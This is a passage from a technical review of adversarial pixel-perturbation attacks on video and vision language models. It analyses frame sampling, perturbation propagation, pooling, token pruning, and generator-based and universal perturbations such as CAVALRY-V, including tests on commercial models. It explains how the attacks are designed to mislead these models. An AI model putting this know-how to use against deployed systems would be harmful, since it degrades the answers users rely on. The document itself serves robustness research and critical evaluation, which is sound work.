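With 1.35 perturbed frames, the success rate is only about two points above the 21 per cent that a nearly harmless disturbance produces on this model. Each additional perturbed frame adds roughly 4 points up to about six frames, and about 11 points after that. Two or three clean frames are apparently enough to keep many answers correct. That makes sense for MSVD-QA, whose short clips usually show one action throughout. In a long video where the answer depends on a single moment, clean frames from elsewhere might not help, and a few perturbed ones could be enough to change the answer.

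The final figure is identical to the white-box result for Vanilla, the variant without the optical-flow mask, so the last step may include other differences between the two attacks. The 17-point rise between 70 and 90 per cent does not have this problem.

Huang and colleagues conclude that choosing frames by optical flow is mismatched with how video models sample. The counts suggest a simpler problem, which is that an attack on a small share of the frames misses most of the sampled ones however it chooses. With 10 per cent of the frames selected, the flow mask hit an average of 1.35 of the eight sampled frames, compared with 0.8 expected from random selection. At 50 per cent, it hit 4.02, compared with 4.00 expected from random selection. The mask therefore hits sampled frames at least as often as chance would.

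In the original FMM-Attack paper, Li and colleagues ran a different test. They perturbed every frame and had the model sample a random subset, so everything the model read was perturbed. The attack generally became stronger as the model sampled more frames, although it worked better at 20 per cent than at 40. Even at those two rates, it lowered the CLIP score substantially. They suggest that the exception came from random fluctuation, together with a minimum effect guaranteed by the flow-based method. The mask cannot be the reason if the attack covered every frame, so fluctuation is the likelier explanation. Together, the two experiments indicate that including clean frames in the sample weakens an attack more than sampling few frames does.

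### Spreading the perturbation to the frames in between

An attacker who doesn't know which frames the target will read can perturb all of them, but generating a separate perturbation for each frame requires a lot of computation. Perturbation propagation avoids much of it. I2V-MLLM computes perturbations only for the key frames, which make up 30 per cent of the total, and fills in the rest. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of filling in the remaining frames.

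Direct copying adds the key frame's perturbation to every frame in its clip. Optical-flow propagation estimates how the picture moves between frames and moves the perturbation with it, so a pattern on a guitarist's hand follows the hand. Linear interpolation blends the perturbations of the key frames before and after each frame, with more weight on the nearer one. The table gives success rates on MSVD-QA, with BLIP-2 as the surrogate. The figures come from the AAAI version of the paper, so some are higher than in the earlier comparison of the four models.

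| Frames in between | Chat-UniVi | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | VideoChat | Video-LLaMA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left clean | 37.69% | 23.34% | 23.67% | 45.89% | 32.65% |
| Optical flow | 34.03% | 32.07% | 42.26% | 62.40% | 42.69% |
| Interpolation | 44.63% | 39.72% | 54.60% | 71.23% | 52.55% |
| Direct copying | 48.39% | 45.54% | 63.09% | 74.91% | 57.98% |

Copying the perturbation from each key frame to the frames that follow works best on every model, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the similarity of consecutive frames. With a key frame every three or four frames in a video at 30 frames per second, a copied perturbation comes from at most about a tenth of a second earlier, and the picture has usually changed little in that time. At a cut between two scenes, however, some frames would receive a perturbation computed for a different picture.

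They also suggest that interpolation dilutes the perturbation. Suppose a pixel's red value changes by +16 in one key frame and by −16 in the next. Halfway between them, the blended change is zero. If every value in both perturbations were +16 or −16 and the signs were unrelated, half the values would cancel at the midpoint and the average size of the change would fall from 16 to 8, whereas copying would keep it at 16.

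Huang and colleagues say that optical-flow propagation may distort the perturbation. One likely cause is that movements rarely equal a whole number of pixels, so the software has to blend neighbouring values, which smooths a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. The vision transformer's patches also stay in place, so a pattern computed for one position in a patch may have less effect after moving a few pixels, even if it stays on the same object. Neither effect has been tested separately, and neither easily explains why this method did worse on Chat-UniVi than leaving the in-between frames unperturbed.

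A perturbation that transfers poorly still does so when it covers every frame. Copying the perturbation to every frame added 25 points to I2V-MLLM's average, but it helped much less when the surrogate was Video-LLaMA. Averaged over the other three video models, copying raised FMM-Attack's success from about 14 to 18 per cent and Vanilla's from 17 to 22, still close to the rates a harmless disturbance would give. The missed frames therefore explain only a small part of why attacks computed on video models transfer badly.

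### What averaging does to a shift in the features

Let fᵢ be the features of clean frame i and sᵢ the shift that the perturbation causes in them. When temporal pooling averages T frames, the result shifts by:

(1/T) Σ (fᵢ + sᵢ) − (1/T) Σ fᵢ = (1/T) Σ sᵢ

Subtracting the clean average from the perturbed one cancels the clean features, leaving the average of the per-frame shifts. Suppose the model averages T = 8 frames and each perturbed frame's features move by a distance d. If only one frame is perturbed, the average moves by d/8. If all eight are perturbed and move in the same direction, the average moves by the full d. If the eight shifts are at right angles to each other, their sum has length √8 · d by Pythagoras's theorem, so the average moves by about 0.35d. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel entirely.

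Between these extremes, the result depends on how similar the shifts are in direction. If all T shifts have length d and every pair has a cosine similarity of c, the average moves by d · √((1 + (T − 1)c) / T). The table shows the results for a model that averages 8 frames and one that averages 64.

| Perturbed frames and their shifts | Shift of the average, 8 frames | Shift of the average, 64 frames |
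|---|---|---|
| One frame | 0.125d | 0.016d |
| All frames, unrelated directions (c = 0) | 0.35d | 0.125d |
| All frames, partly aligned (c = 0.5) | 0.75d | 0.71d |
| All frames, same direction (c = 1) | d | d |

When temporal pooling averages features over more frames, the effect of perturbing a single frame nearly disappears. Feature shifts that are unrelated from frame to frame also become much weaker, but partly aligned shifts hardly change because averaging preserves what they share. Copying a perturbation across similar frames should produce similar shifts, although the encoder is nonlinear, so the same pixel change can affect different frames differently.

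An attack can also optimise for agreement between frames. I2V-MLLM does this by including features averaged over time in its encoder loss. Huang and colleagues found that combining this term with one based on each frame's own average worked better than using either alone. TVA's frame-to-frame loss instead rewards perturbed features that differ between neighbouring frames. This might weaken an attack on a model that averages over time, but the loss contributed so little in TVA's own tests that the conflict may hardly matter.

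The average shifts by exactly d/8, but that need not cause an eighth of the damage. A small shift in one direction may change the language model's output more than a large shift in another. Some models also receive features that are not averaged over time. Video-ChatGPT, for instance, also keeps one vector for each frame, so a single perturbed frame barely moves the time averages but its own vector reaches the projector without being averaged with other frames.

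FMM-Attack's results on Video-ChatGPT come closest to testing the arithmetic. When the attack could change 80, 60, 40 or 20 per cent of the frames, the fall in GPT-3.5's score was 77, 63, 37 and 29 per cent of the fall when it could change them all. This is roughly what averaging would produce if the shifts were aligned. The figures for GPT-4's scores are 84, 63, 40 and 46 per cent, so the pattern is not precise. On Video-LLaMA, after subtracting the 21 per cent floor, changing half the frames produced less than a third of the full effect.

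But Video-LLaMA combines its frames with a second Q-Former instead of averaging them, so a model can reduce the effect of a minority of perturbed frames without temporal pooling. None of the four targets in the transfer tests simply averages features over the whole clip, as Video-ChatGPT does, so those tests cannot show how temporal pooling affects a transferred perturbation.

*VIDDoS* (Tang et al.) makes the strongest claim about dilution, that temporal sampling and pooling weaken small pixel changes before they reach the decoder. That is partly why it uses a visible patch. The patch did far better than a full-frame pattern limited to small changes, but the comparison does not isolate pooling, because the patch covers only one area, stays in the same place on every frame and changes its pixels much more. If the full-frame pattern was also the same on every frame, averaging over time should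 have preserved it comparatively well. The small size of its pixel changes is a simpler explanation for its failure.

A direct test would compare the same perturbation before and after averaging. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) defines a suitable measure, the retention rate, for the encoders of video generators. It is the squared distance between clean and perturbed features after a temporal operation, divided by the squared distance before it. One operation replaces each frame with the average of itself and the two frames on each side. With a linear encoder and equally strong perturbations, the rate would be 0.2 if the perturbations on different frames were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. These operations average pixels before the encoder, whereas temporal pooling averages features after it, but the same ratio would work for both.

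### Merging similar tokens

Token compression can weaken a perturbation, leave it intact or make it more prominent, depending on which tokens the model merges or drops. Chat-UniVi merges tokens by averaging clusters of similar ones within each group of frames that it treats as one event.

Suppose ten tokens showing a plain wall form one cluster. If the perturbation shifts one of them by d and that token stays in the cluster, the merged token shifts by d/10. If all ten shift by d in the same direction, the merged token also shifts by d. But if the one perturbed token moves far enough from the others, it leaves the cluster. It may then distort another cluster, or form its own and keep its full shift. A perturbation can also make tokens from different objects look alike. Averaging them then loses information that the model would have kept from the clean video.

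In the propagation tests, when only the key frames were perturbed, Chat-UniVi's success rate was 11 points lower than with direct copying, while the other three models' rates were 22 to 39 points lower. Chat-UniVi's drop may be smaller because it puts perturbed frames into separate events, so their features are not averaged with those of the clean frames around them. This explanation is speculative, because the models also differ in their encoders and in how many frames they read.

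For the same reason, I2V-MLLM's comparatively low success rate against Chat-UniVi does not show that merging tokens protects the model. Unlike VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, Chat-UniVi does not contain the surrogate's encoder. LLaVA-NeXT-Video also has a different encoder, and the attack's success rate against it is slightly lower than against Chat-UniVi, even though it doesn't cluster tokens. Chat-UniVi's clustering has no trained parameters, so researchers could vary the number of clusters while keeping the encoder and the perturbed videos fixed. This would test the effect of merging far better than comparing different models.

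### Pruning tokens by importance

Pruning ranks the visual tokens by importance, often measured by how much attention they receive, and keeps only the highest-ranked. This removes any perturbation on the discarded tokens, while a perturbation on a kept token survives at full strength and makes up a larger share of the language model's visual input. The perturbation may also change the ranking, so that the model keeps background tokens and discards those showing the relevant object.

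Zhang, Liu and colleagues studied these effects on still images in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* (2026). They attacked the features of LLaVA's encoder with VEAttack, an existing method that lowers the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features. The tokens that received the most attention were also the most distorted. Keeping only those tokens concentrates the distortion, which is why Zhang, Liu and colleagues call compression a "distortion concentrator".

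An ordinary attack does not necessarily cause more wrong answers. Part of VEAttack's perturbation distorts tokens that the model later drops. When LLaVA kept 16 tokens, its accuracy was 49.7 per cent under the ordinary attack and 44.4 per cent under an attack computed only on the 16 highest-ranked tokens. The CAGE attack also concentrates on tokens likely to be kept, but it doesn't need to know how many the target keeps. It weights each token by its chance of surviving over a range of possible budgets, and it tries to raise the ranking of the most distorted tokens.

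The table gives LLaVA's percentage accuracy on clean images, under VEAttack and under CAGE, in that order. The compressed rows are averages over five compression methods, and ε was only 2.

| Visual tokens kept | GQA | TextVQA | VQA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 (all) | 60.3 / 42.3 / 39.4 | 57.5 / 34.7 / 26.5 | 74.5 / 55.8 / 49.4 |
| 192 | 56.1 / 40.8 / 36.2 | 56.7 / 33.5 / 23.4 | 73.4 / 55.4 / 47.2 |
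| 64 | 52.6 / 40.2 / 34.9 | 53.4 / 31.1 / 18.9 | 69.8 / 54.0 / 45.0 |
| 16 | 46.2 / 38.7 / 33.1 | 40.1 / 25.5 / 15.7 | 61.6 / 50.3 / 42.9 |
| 0 (no image) | 21.7 | 10.3 | 44.3 |

Accuracy under attack falls as the model keeps fewer tokens, but clean accuracy falls too. On GQA, VEAttack lowers the full model's accuracy by 18 points and the 16-token model's by 7.5. The compressed model has fewer correct answers to lose, and some of those it still gets right need little visual information. CAGE does more damage than VEAttack at every token budget, but on GQA it also lowers the accuracy of compressed models by fewer points than that of the full model. On VQA-v2, the loss under CAGE stays near 25 points down to 64 tokens and then shrinks. Compression adds most to the damage on TextVQA, which asks about writing in the image. The loss under CAGE grows from 31 points with all tokens to 34.5 with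 64. A word may occupy only a few tokens, so an attack only has to spoil those to make the model misread it.

Merging the leftover tokens gave no visible protection against CAGE. VisionZip and PruMerge merge the tokens they do not select into those they keep, and with 64 tokens they scored 43.0 and 43.9 per cent on VQA-v2 under CAGE. DivPrune, which tries to keep a varied set of tokens and does not merge the rest, scored 48.3 per cent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain that CAGE uses attention to predict which tokens will survive, and attention is a poorer guide to what DivPrune keeps. Which tokens a model keeps seems to matter more here than whether it merges the rest.

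### When the ranking changes

*Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that pruning tokens can increase the harm even from random noise. The researchers added noise of up to 16 or 32 per colour value to images from POPE, a set of questions about which objects are present. LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL then pruned tokens at the second layer of the language model. The noise lowered accuracy more with pruning than without it, and the drop grew as the models kept fewer tokens.

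In a test to find the cause of the lost accuracy, the models received noisy images but had to keep the tokens ranked highest for the clean image. Most of the accuracy came back. The noise had left the content of the tokens largely usable but changed which ones the models kept. For optimised perturbations, damage to the kept tokens probably matters more, since such attacks distort features much more than noise does.

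Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, tested how token selection contributes to failures under attack. They collected images for which LLaVA answered correctly with all tokens but wrongly after compression, then swapped 7.5 per cent of the directly retained tokens for discarded ones without changing the perturbation. Random swaps corrected 17.4 per cent of the answers, while swaps chosen with knowledge of the right answer corrected 42.0 per cent. Token selection therefore causes some of these failures, although most answers stayed wrong after a swap of this size.

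They also measured how often an ordinary attack depends on compression. On POPE, VEAttack overturned 38.65 per cent of LLaVA's correct answers with all tokens present. Failures that appeared only with VisionZip's compression averaged 5.15 per cent of the questions that both versions had answered correctly before the attack. This figure is not the net effect of compression, because it omits answers that the attack overturned only without compression. It still suggests that most of the damage does not require compression. The same may well be true of attacks such as I2V-MLLM and TVA, which also disturb encoder features without taking pruning into account.

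CIRA, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, is an attack designed for compressed models. It reverses the ranking of tokens while preserving the content of the important ones, so the compressed model discards content that the full model can still use. Across 12 combinations of dataset and compression method, CIRA caused compression-specific failures in 20.35 per cent of cases on average and overturned only 6.92 per cent of the full model's answers. A developer who tested only the uncompressed model would miss most of these failures.

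The attack by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues has the same aim but depends more on the details of the target. In their white-box tests, performance under attack differed by an average of 47.61 percentage points between uncompressed and compressed models. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on VisionZip and VisPruner, it caused compression-specific failures in only 2 to 4 per cent of cases on average. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues designed it for question-guided pruning inside the language model, whereas VisionZip selects tokens before they reach the language model. An attack designed for the wrong compression method may lose most of its effect.

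Some kinds of token pruning may make a model more robust. Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, removed visual tokens that fit poorly with the text, which reduced unsafe answers and hallucinations on image benchmarks. Removing the tokens that fit best had the opposite effect, and standard pruning methods mostly did not help. If a perturbation pushes tokens far outside the range the language model normally receives, this kind of pruning might discard them, but the main experiments test other kinds of failure.

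The evidence suggests that compression built into the projector makes a model more vulnerable. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found in *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* that projectors that reduce the number of visual tokens were substantially more vulnerable than those that keep them all. A Q-Former is a compressing projector, and the two video models most affected by I2V-MLLM both use one. But they also share the surrogate's weights, which is enough to explain why they were more affected.

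In the one relevant experiment on video, Zhu and colleagues studied harmful content that models failed to report even though it appeared in every sampled frame, as a small overlay or a faint blend. They removed the compression stage and confirmed that it had been discarding the evidence. Compression can therefore erase a small, persistent detail, but the experiment does not show that it would erase an adversarial perturbation, because the inserts were ordinary pictures, not computed to mislead an encoder.

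### Resizing and re-encoding

Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, so it affects a perturbation much as temporal pooling affects a shift in the features. If a frame's width and height are halved by averaging blocks of four pixels, four changes of +16 remain +16, but two of +16 and two of −16 cancel. Changes of 16 with random signs have a typical size of 8 after averaging. Resizing also moves the pattern relative to the vision transformer's patches. An attacker with full access can include resizing in the gradient calculation, but a transfer attacker has to guess the target's resolution.

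Saving the perturbed frames as an ordinary video file could do more damage to the perturbation. Common video formats discard fine detail, usually store colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction, and encode many frames as differences from others. Faint patterns that change from pixel to pixel and from frame to frame take many bits to store, so strong compression tends to smooth them out. A pattern copied across several frames might survive better where the picture is still, but this is a prediction based on how the formats work.

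Few measurements bear on either step. Li and colleagues suggest compression as a defence against FMM-Attack but do not report testing it. Huang and colleagues do not separate the effect of resizing or re-encoding from the rest of the transfer loss. The closest figures come from Lu and colleagues' tests on action detectors, where dropping, smoothing and resampling frames recovered only a small part of the performance lost to TVA. Those operations change the frames or their timing but do not reproduce a video format's effect on fine detail.

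Zhu and colleagues applied eleven defences to video language models, including methods that compress and reconstruct each frame, and found that they gave little protection. But the attacks hide or insert recognisable content, which such methods are meant to preserve, so the defences' failure is little evidence of how they would affect small perturbations. In tests on commercial systems, a successful attack shows that enough of the perturbation survived the service's processing, but not how much was lost or at which step.

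## Trained generators and universal perturbations against recent and commercial models

FMM-Attack, I2V-MLLM and TVA all compute a new perturbation for each video, which is slow. A 165-second clip at 30 frames per second has 4,950 frames, so running 50 steps of PGD on every frame would take 247,500 forward passes through the surrogate and as many backward passes. Perturbing only 30 per cent of the frames, as I2V-MLLM does, would still take about 74,000 of each.

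Trained generators and universal perturbations avoid most of this work. A trained generator is a network that takes a frame and outputs a perturbation for it in one pass, so optimisation is needed only during training. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern used for every frame of every video. Both methods can perturb every frame with little computation, so it hardly matters which frames the target model samples. However, their perturbations are less closely fitted to each video than PGD's, because the same network or pattern has to work on all videos.

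A "universal" perturbation works across different videos, but it does not necessarily transfer between models. For instance, Tang and colleagues trained visible patches for LLaVA-NeXT-Video that also lengthened its answers on similar datasets outside the patches' training data, but these tests all used the same model.

### How CAVALRY-V trains its generator

CAVALRY-V, which Zhang and colleagues presented in July 2025, is a generator designed to attack video language models. Its surrogate is InternVL2.5-1B, a small open model that accepts images and video. Zhang and colleagues chose this version because they had limited GPU memory, and they expect a larger surrogate to produce a stronger attack. The generator G is a U-Net, a network that compresses an image and then expands it back to full size. It outputs a perturbation with ε = 16.

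Training adjusts the generator to make this sum as large as possible:

L = 0.1 · L_answer + 20 · L_visual + 10 · L_auxiliary

L_answer = average of −log P( aₜ | V + G(V), Q, preceding words ) over the words aₜ of the correct answer

L_visual = ‖ E(V) − E(V + G(V)) ‖²

L_auxiliary = ‖ F(V) − F(V + G(V)) ‖²

The answer loss measures how unlikely the correct answer becomes. If the surrogate gives the word "guitar" a probability of 0.8 on the clean video, that word adds 0.22 to the sum that is then averaged. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30. The visual loss is the squared distance between clean and perturbed features in the surrogate's encoder E, much like TVA's distance loss.

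The auxiliary loss measures the same distance in F, a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on perturbed images. The features of such a network change more smoothly as the pixels change. Zhang and colleagues include this loss because they expect perturbations that disturb smoother features to transfer better.

Zhang and colleagues first trained the generator on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images, for 1.4 million steps of 64 images each, or about 90 million images. The question was always "Describe what you see in this image", and the caption served as the correct answer. They then trained it on varied questions about images, and finally on the videos of Video-MME, a question-answering benchmark. In this last stage, each batch held frames from one video with a shared question and answer.

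Training requires questions and answers, but the finished generator takes only frames as input, so an attacker doesn't need to know what a user will ask. The generator also processes each frame separately. The video stage can therefore train it to produce perturbations that work on video frames, but not to compare one frame with the next.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the three losses separately, but they compared the full training with the first stage alone. The full training gave a stronger attack on every target. Because the later stages added both varied questions and video, the comparison does not show how much the video contributed.

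### Four image methods applied to video

Zhang and colleagues compared CAVALRY-V with four earlier methods, three of which they had to adapt from still images:

- GCMA is a generator that its developers trained on images to attack video classifiers. It comes from a team that includes Wei, who led the work on I2V.
- CWA optimises a perturbation step by step against several surrogates at once. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues gave all the frames within each second the same perturbation.
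- AnyAttack is a generator for targeted attacks, which make an image resemble a chosen one. Zhang and colleagues chose the target images at random, since any wrong answer would do.
- X-Transfer is a universal perturbation computed on a large pool of CLIP models. Zhang and colleagues added the published pattern to every frame.

These adaptations put some of the rivals at a disadvantage. CWA's perturbation may not suit a frame that appears most of a second later, and AnyAttack is optimised to reach a target that the test ignores. X-Transfer may also have had a tighter bound. *DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows X-Transfer in setting ε to 12 for untargeted attacks. If Zhang and colleagues used X-Transfer's published pattern without rescaling it, CAVALRY-V could change each colour value by a third more than X-Transfer could.

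### Scores on seven models

The test was MMBench-Video, which Fang, Mao and colleagues (2024) built from 609 YouTube clips averaging 165 seconds. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 3 by how closely it matches the reference answer. The table gives average scores, and lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Target | Clean | GCMA | CWA | AnyAttack | X-Transfer | CAVALRY-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
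| InternVL2.5-8B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.45 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Aria | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.56 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.52 | 1.49 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.41 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.88 | 1.80 | 1.77 | 1.74 | 1.71 | 1.70 |

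CAVALRY-V produces the lowest score on every model, but the drops are small, ranging from 0.10 on Aria to 0.20 on Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini, or 6 to 14 per cent of the clean score. Fang and colleagues found that reducing the input from eight frames to one lowered the score from 1.63 to 0.78, which is more than four times CAVALRY-V's largest drop.

Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 22.8 per cent over the best rival. This figure compares how far the attacks lowered the models' scores. CAVALRY-V's drops across seven models total 1.13 points, which is 22.8 per cent more than the 0.92 total for the best rival on each model. The difference averages 0.03 points per model on a scale of 0 to 3. On GPT-4.1 mini, CAVALRY-V lowered the score by 0.18 and X-Transfer by 0.17, a difference of 0.01 that the paper lists as a gain of 5.9 per cent.

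The scores for the two commercial models are probably also based on fewer questions. MMBench-Video has 1,998 questions, but the commercial models' hallucination scores are always multiples of 0.25, as they would be with four questions, and their mathematical calculation scores are multiples of a third. Across all 26 abilities, the gaps between possible scores suggest a sample of about 300 questions at most. With 300 questions, a lead of 0.01 amounts to three marks, which could come from a single answer.

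The table has no row for random noise, but GCMA roughly shows the effect of a nearly harmless perturbation. It lowered the open models' scores by only 0.01 or 0.02, so the larger drops under CAVALRY-V are probably real damage. The commercial results are harder to interpret, because GCMA lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by 0.08 and Gemini's by 0.11, which is more than half of Gemini's drop under CAVALRY-V. Either these two models are more sensitive to any disturbance or the small sample makes their scores unstable.

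### A target with a closely related encoder

InternVL2.5-8B should be the easiest of the seven targets because it belongs to the same family as the surrogate. According to Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models*, the 1B and 8B versions start from the same pre-trained encoder, which has 300 million parameters. The developers then fine-tuned every part of each model separately and gave the 8B version an additional stage of encoder training, so the two finished encoders are similar but have different weights. The language models come from different families, Qwen and InternLM.

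Yet CAVALRY-V lowered the 8B model's score by 0.19, slightly less than it lowered Qwen2.5-VL's. In the I2V-MLLM experiments, by contrast, performance fell far more for models that contained parts of the surrogate than for the others.

Fine-tuning might have made the two InternVL encoders different enough to weaken the attack. But fine-tuning gave the action detector AdaTAD little protection from TVA, which used only half the ε. A weak generator is at least as likely an explanation. If its perturbations barely affect InternVL2.5-1B itself, they should have little effect on a related encoder. Zhang and colleagues do not report the surrogate's own score under attack, which would distinguish poor transfer from a weak attack. The 8B model's language model may also be more robust to damaged features.

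### Motion consistency and stored knowledge

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each perturbation follows the movement in the video:

NFC = 1 − ‖ W(δₜ₋₁) − δₜ ‖ / ‖ δₜ ‖

W moves the previous frame's perturbation along the optical flow, and the formula compares the result with the current frame's perturbation. A perturbation that moves exactly with the picture scores 1. Two unrelated patterns of equal size score about −0.41, because their difference is √2 times as large as either pattern.

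CAVALRY-V scored 0.84, uniform noise −0.53, AnyAttack −4.07 and GCMA −5.99. The last two scores are odd because the score cannot fall below −1 if a perturbation has the same overall size in every frame and the warping preserves that size. Under those conditions, the difference is at most twice as large as the perturbation. The perturbations in some frames may have been close to zero, which would make the ratio of the difference to the perturbation very large.

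CAVALRY-V's high score is plausible even though its generator sees one frame at a time, since similar frames should lead to similar perturbations. This may reduce visible flicker, but there is little sign that it makes the attack stronger. X-Transfer, whose pattern stays still while the picture moves, was the best rival on most targets. Huang and colleagues likewise found that moving I2V-MLLM's perturbations along the optical flow made the attack weaker than copying them.

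The attack can fail when a model can answer from its training. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the attacked model mistook a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat and got two further questions wrong, but it still correctly explained what a non-Newtonian fluid is, which requires no picture. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack mainly breaks the link between the video and the answer.

A single example is weak evidence, but some of the scores for individual abilities are consistent with it. InternVL2.5-8B lost 0.44 points on recognising objects but only 0.07 on identifying a video's topic, which a model can often infer from a few clues. Its overall perception score fell by 0.21 and its reasoning score by 0.14. On GPT-4.1 mini, however, reasoning fell slightly more than perception.

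### Perturbations from older models on newer ones

Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare older and newer models more directly in the *VMDT* benchmark. They ran FMM-Attack on three older video models, InternVideo2Chat, VideoChat2 and Video-LLaVA, with ε set to 8, and perturbed the frames that each model read. With full access to the models, the attack overturned 85 to 94 per cent of correct answers, a much higher rate than Huang and colleagues obtained with white-box FMM-Attack when most frames stayed clean.

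For each of the 1,523 cases in which the attack had worked, Potter and colleagues joined the eight perturbed frames into one short video and the clean frames into another. They gave both videos to 19 newer models with multiple-choice questions. The table shows some of the results.

| Target | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-1B | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.7% | 84.4% |
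| InternVL2.5-78B | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.3% | 71.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 76.8% | 71.0% |

The average drop across all 19 models was 2.2 points, and the largest was 5.8, for Nova Pro. All of these perturbations had fooled the model they were made on, and every frame of the short videos was perturbed, so the small drops cannot be explained by models missing the perturbed frames. Potter and colleagues conclude that the perturbations are fairly specific to each model.

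Their surrogates were video models, and perturbations computed on video models had also transferred poorly in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The experiment therefore shows that newer models resist this kind of perturbation, but it did not test perturbations computed on an image encoder they share.

Within model families, larger versions tended to lose less accuracy. The InternVL2.5 results suggest that the vision encoder is not the only reason. The 1B and 8B versions start from the same encoder, yet the smaller one lost 4.1 points and the larger one 1.3. The 8B version's language model is more than ten times as large, which may help it answer from partly damaged features. (The 4B version lost 4.5 points, so the trend is not smooth.)

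### Why the effects look smaller than on older models

I2V-MLLM and CAVALRY-V both used an ε of 16. I2V-MLLM reduced the accuracy of Chat-UniVi and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, the two targets that share no components with its surrogate, by about a third. CAVALRY-V reduced no model's score by more than 14 per cent. Several differences between the experiments could explain this gap.

The scoring method greatly affects how strong an attack appears. TVA, also with ε at 16, had a success rate of 48.8 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash, while CAVALRY-V lowered the same model's average score by 13 per cent. A success rate ignores answers that improve under attack, but those answers raise an average score. MMBench-Video also gives partial credit, so an answer can get worse and still earn marks. The two experiments used different attacks and questions, so scoring explains only part of the gap.

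The choice of benchmark is a less clear explanation. Fang and colleagues found that a single frame gave 89 per cent of the eight-frame score on MSVD-QA, but only 48 per cent on MMBench-Video. Answers on MMBench-Video therefore depend more on what the video shows, which should make them easier to disrupt. However, the models score only about half marks on its clean videos, so there are fewer correct answers for an attack to change.

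Newer models also process more of each video. Chen and colleagues describe training InternVL2.5 on 32 or 64 frames per video at 448 by 448 pixels, compared with the eight frames of 224 by 224 pixels in LLaVA-NeXT-Video's sample code. CAVALRY-V perturbs every frame, so using more frames does not give the model any clean ones. The extra frames may still help if the attack damages some frames less than others.

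The effect was also small on still images, so frame sampling and pooling are unlikely to be the main reason it was small on video. Zhang and colleagues tested their generator on MME, an image benchmark with a maximum score of 2,800. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 2,122 to 1,900 (10 per cent) and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 2,395 to 2,244 (6 per cent). X-Transfer lowered Gemini's score slightly more than the generator did.

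The remaining possible explanations for the difference are stronger target models and weaker attacks. The results from Potter and colleagues support the first, at least for perturbations from video surrogates. But TVA's high success rate on a fairly recent version of LLaVA-NeXT suggests the second, since TVA used the target's own encoder and optimised the perturbation for each video, while a generator trained on an unrelated encoder does neither. Testing CAVALRY-V's perturbed videos on Chat-UniVi and Video-LLaMA would show how much of the difference is due to the targets, but nobody appears to have done this.

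### Tests from 2026

GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old, and published tests on their successors mostly use still images. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, October 2026) is a recent exception that attacks driving footage, though on open models. It computes perturbations on LanguageBind, concentrating on detected objects and moving areas. The reported success rates are 71 per cent on Video-LLaVA and 84.2 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose MMBench-Video score fell by only 0.20 under CAVALRY-V.

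These rates are hard to compare with others because Bin Jahlan and colleagues measure how many words two descriptions share. "The car ahead is slowing down" and "A vehicle in front begins to brake" share none, so such a measure would treat a harmless rewording as a complete change of meaning. The higher success rate on Qwen2.5-VL is also suspicious. Of the two models, only Video-LLaVA is built on the surrogate's encoder, so it should have been the easier target.

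Some evidence from still images suggests that newer commercial models are more robust. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested attacks that alter both an image and its caption, then asked models whether the two matched. An older attack, SGA, succeeded 69 per cent of the time on both GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, but 33 per cent on GPT-5 nano and 47 per cent on GPT-5 mini. Because the captions changed too, better handling of text may account for part of the improvement.

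More robust models can still be fooled. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows perturbed images that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 misdescribed, although these are selected examples, not success rates. *DarkLLM* reports targeted attacks that worked on more than half of the images it gave to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. It combines the two approaches in this section by training a generator to produce universal perturbations. A language model turns a written instruction into a vector, and a second network turns that vector and random noise into a pattern. The image is not an input, so the same pattern can be added to any image. Without a target, *DarkLLM* did about as well as X-Transfer at spoiling image captions, at 19 per cent against 21 on one dataset and 19 against 18.5 on another.

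Two other image attacks approach transfer differently. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) introduces MPCAttack, which combines features from models trained in different ways so that the perturbation depends less on any one of them. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) trains one pattern to steer any image towards a chosen target, and reports that it succeeds more often on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 than earlier universal patterns did.

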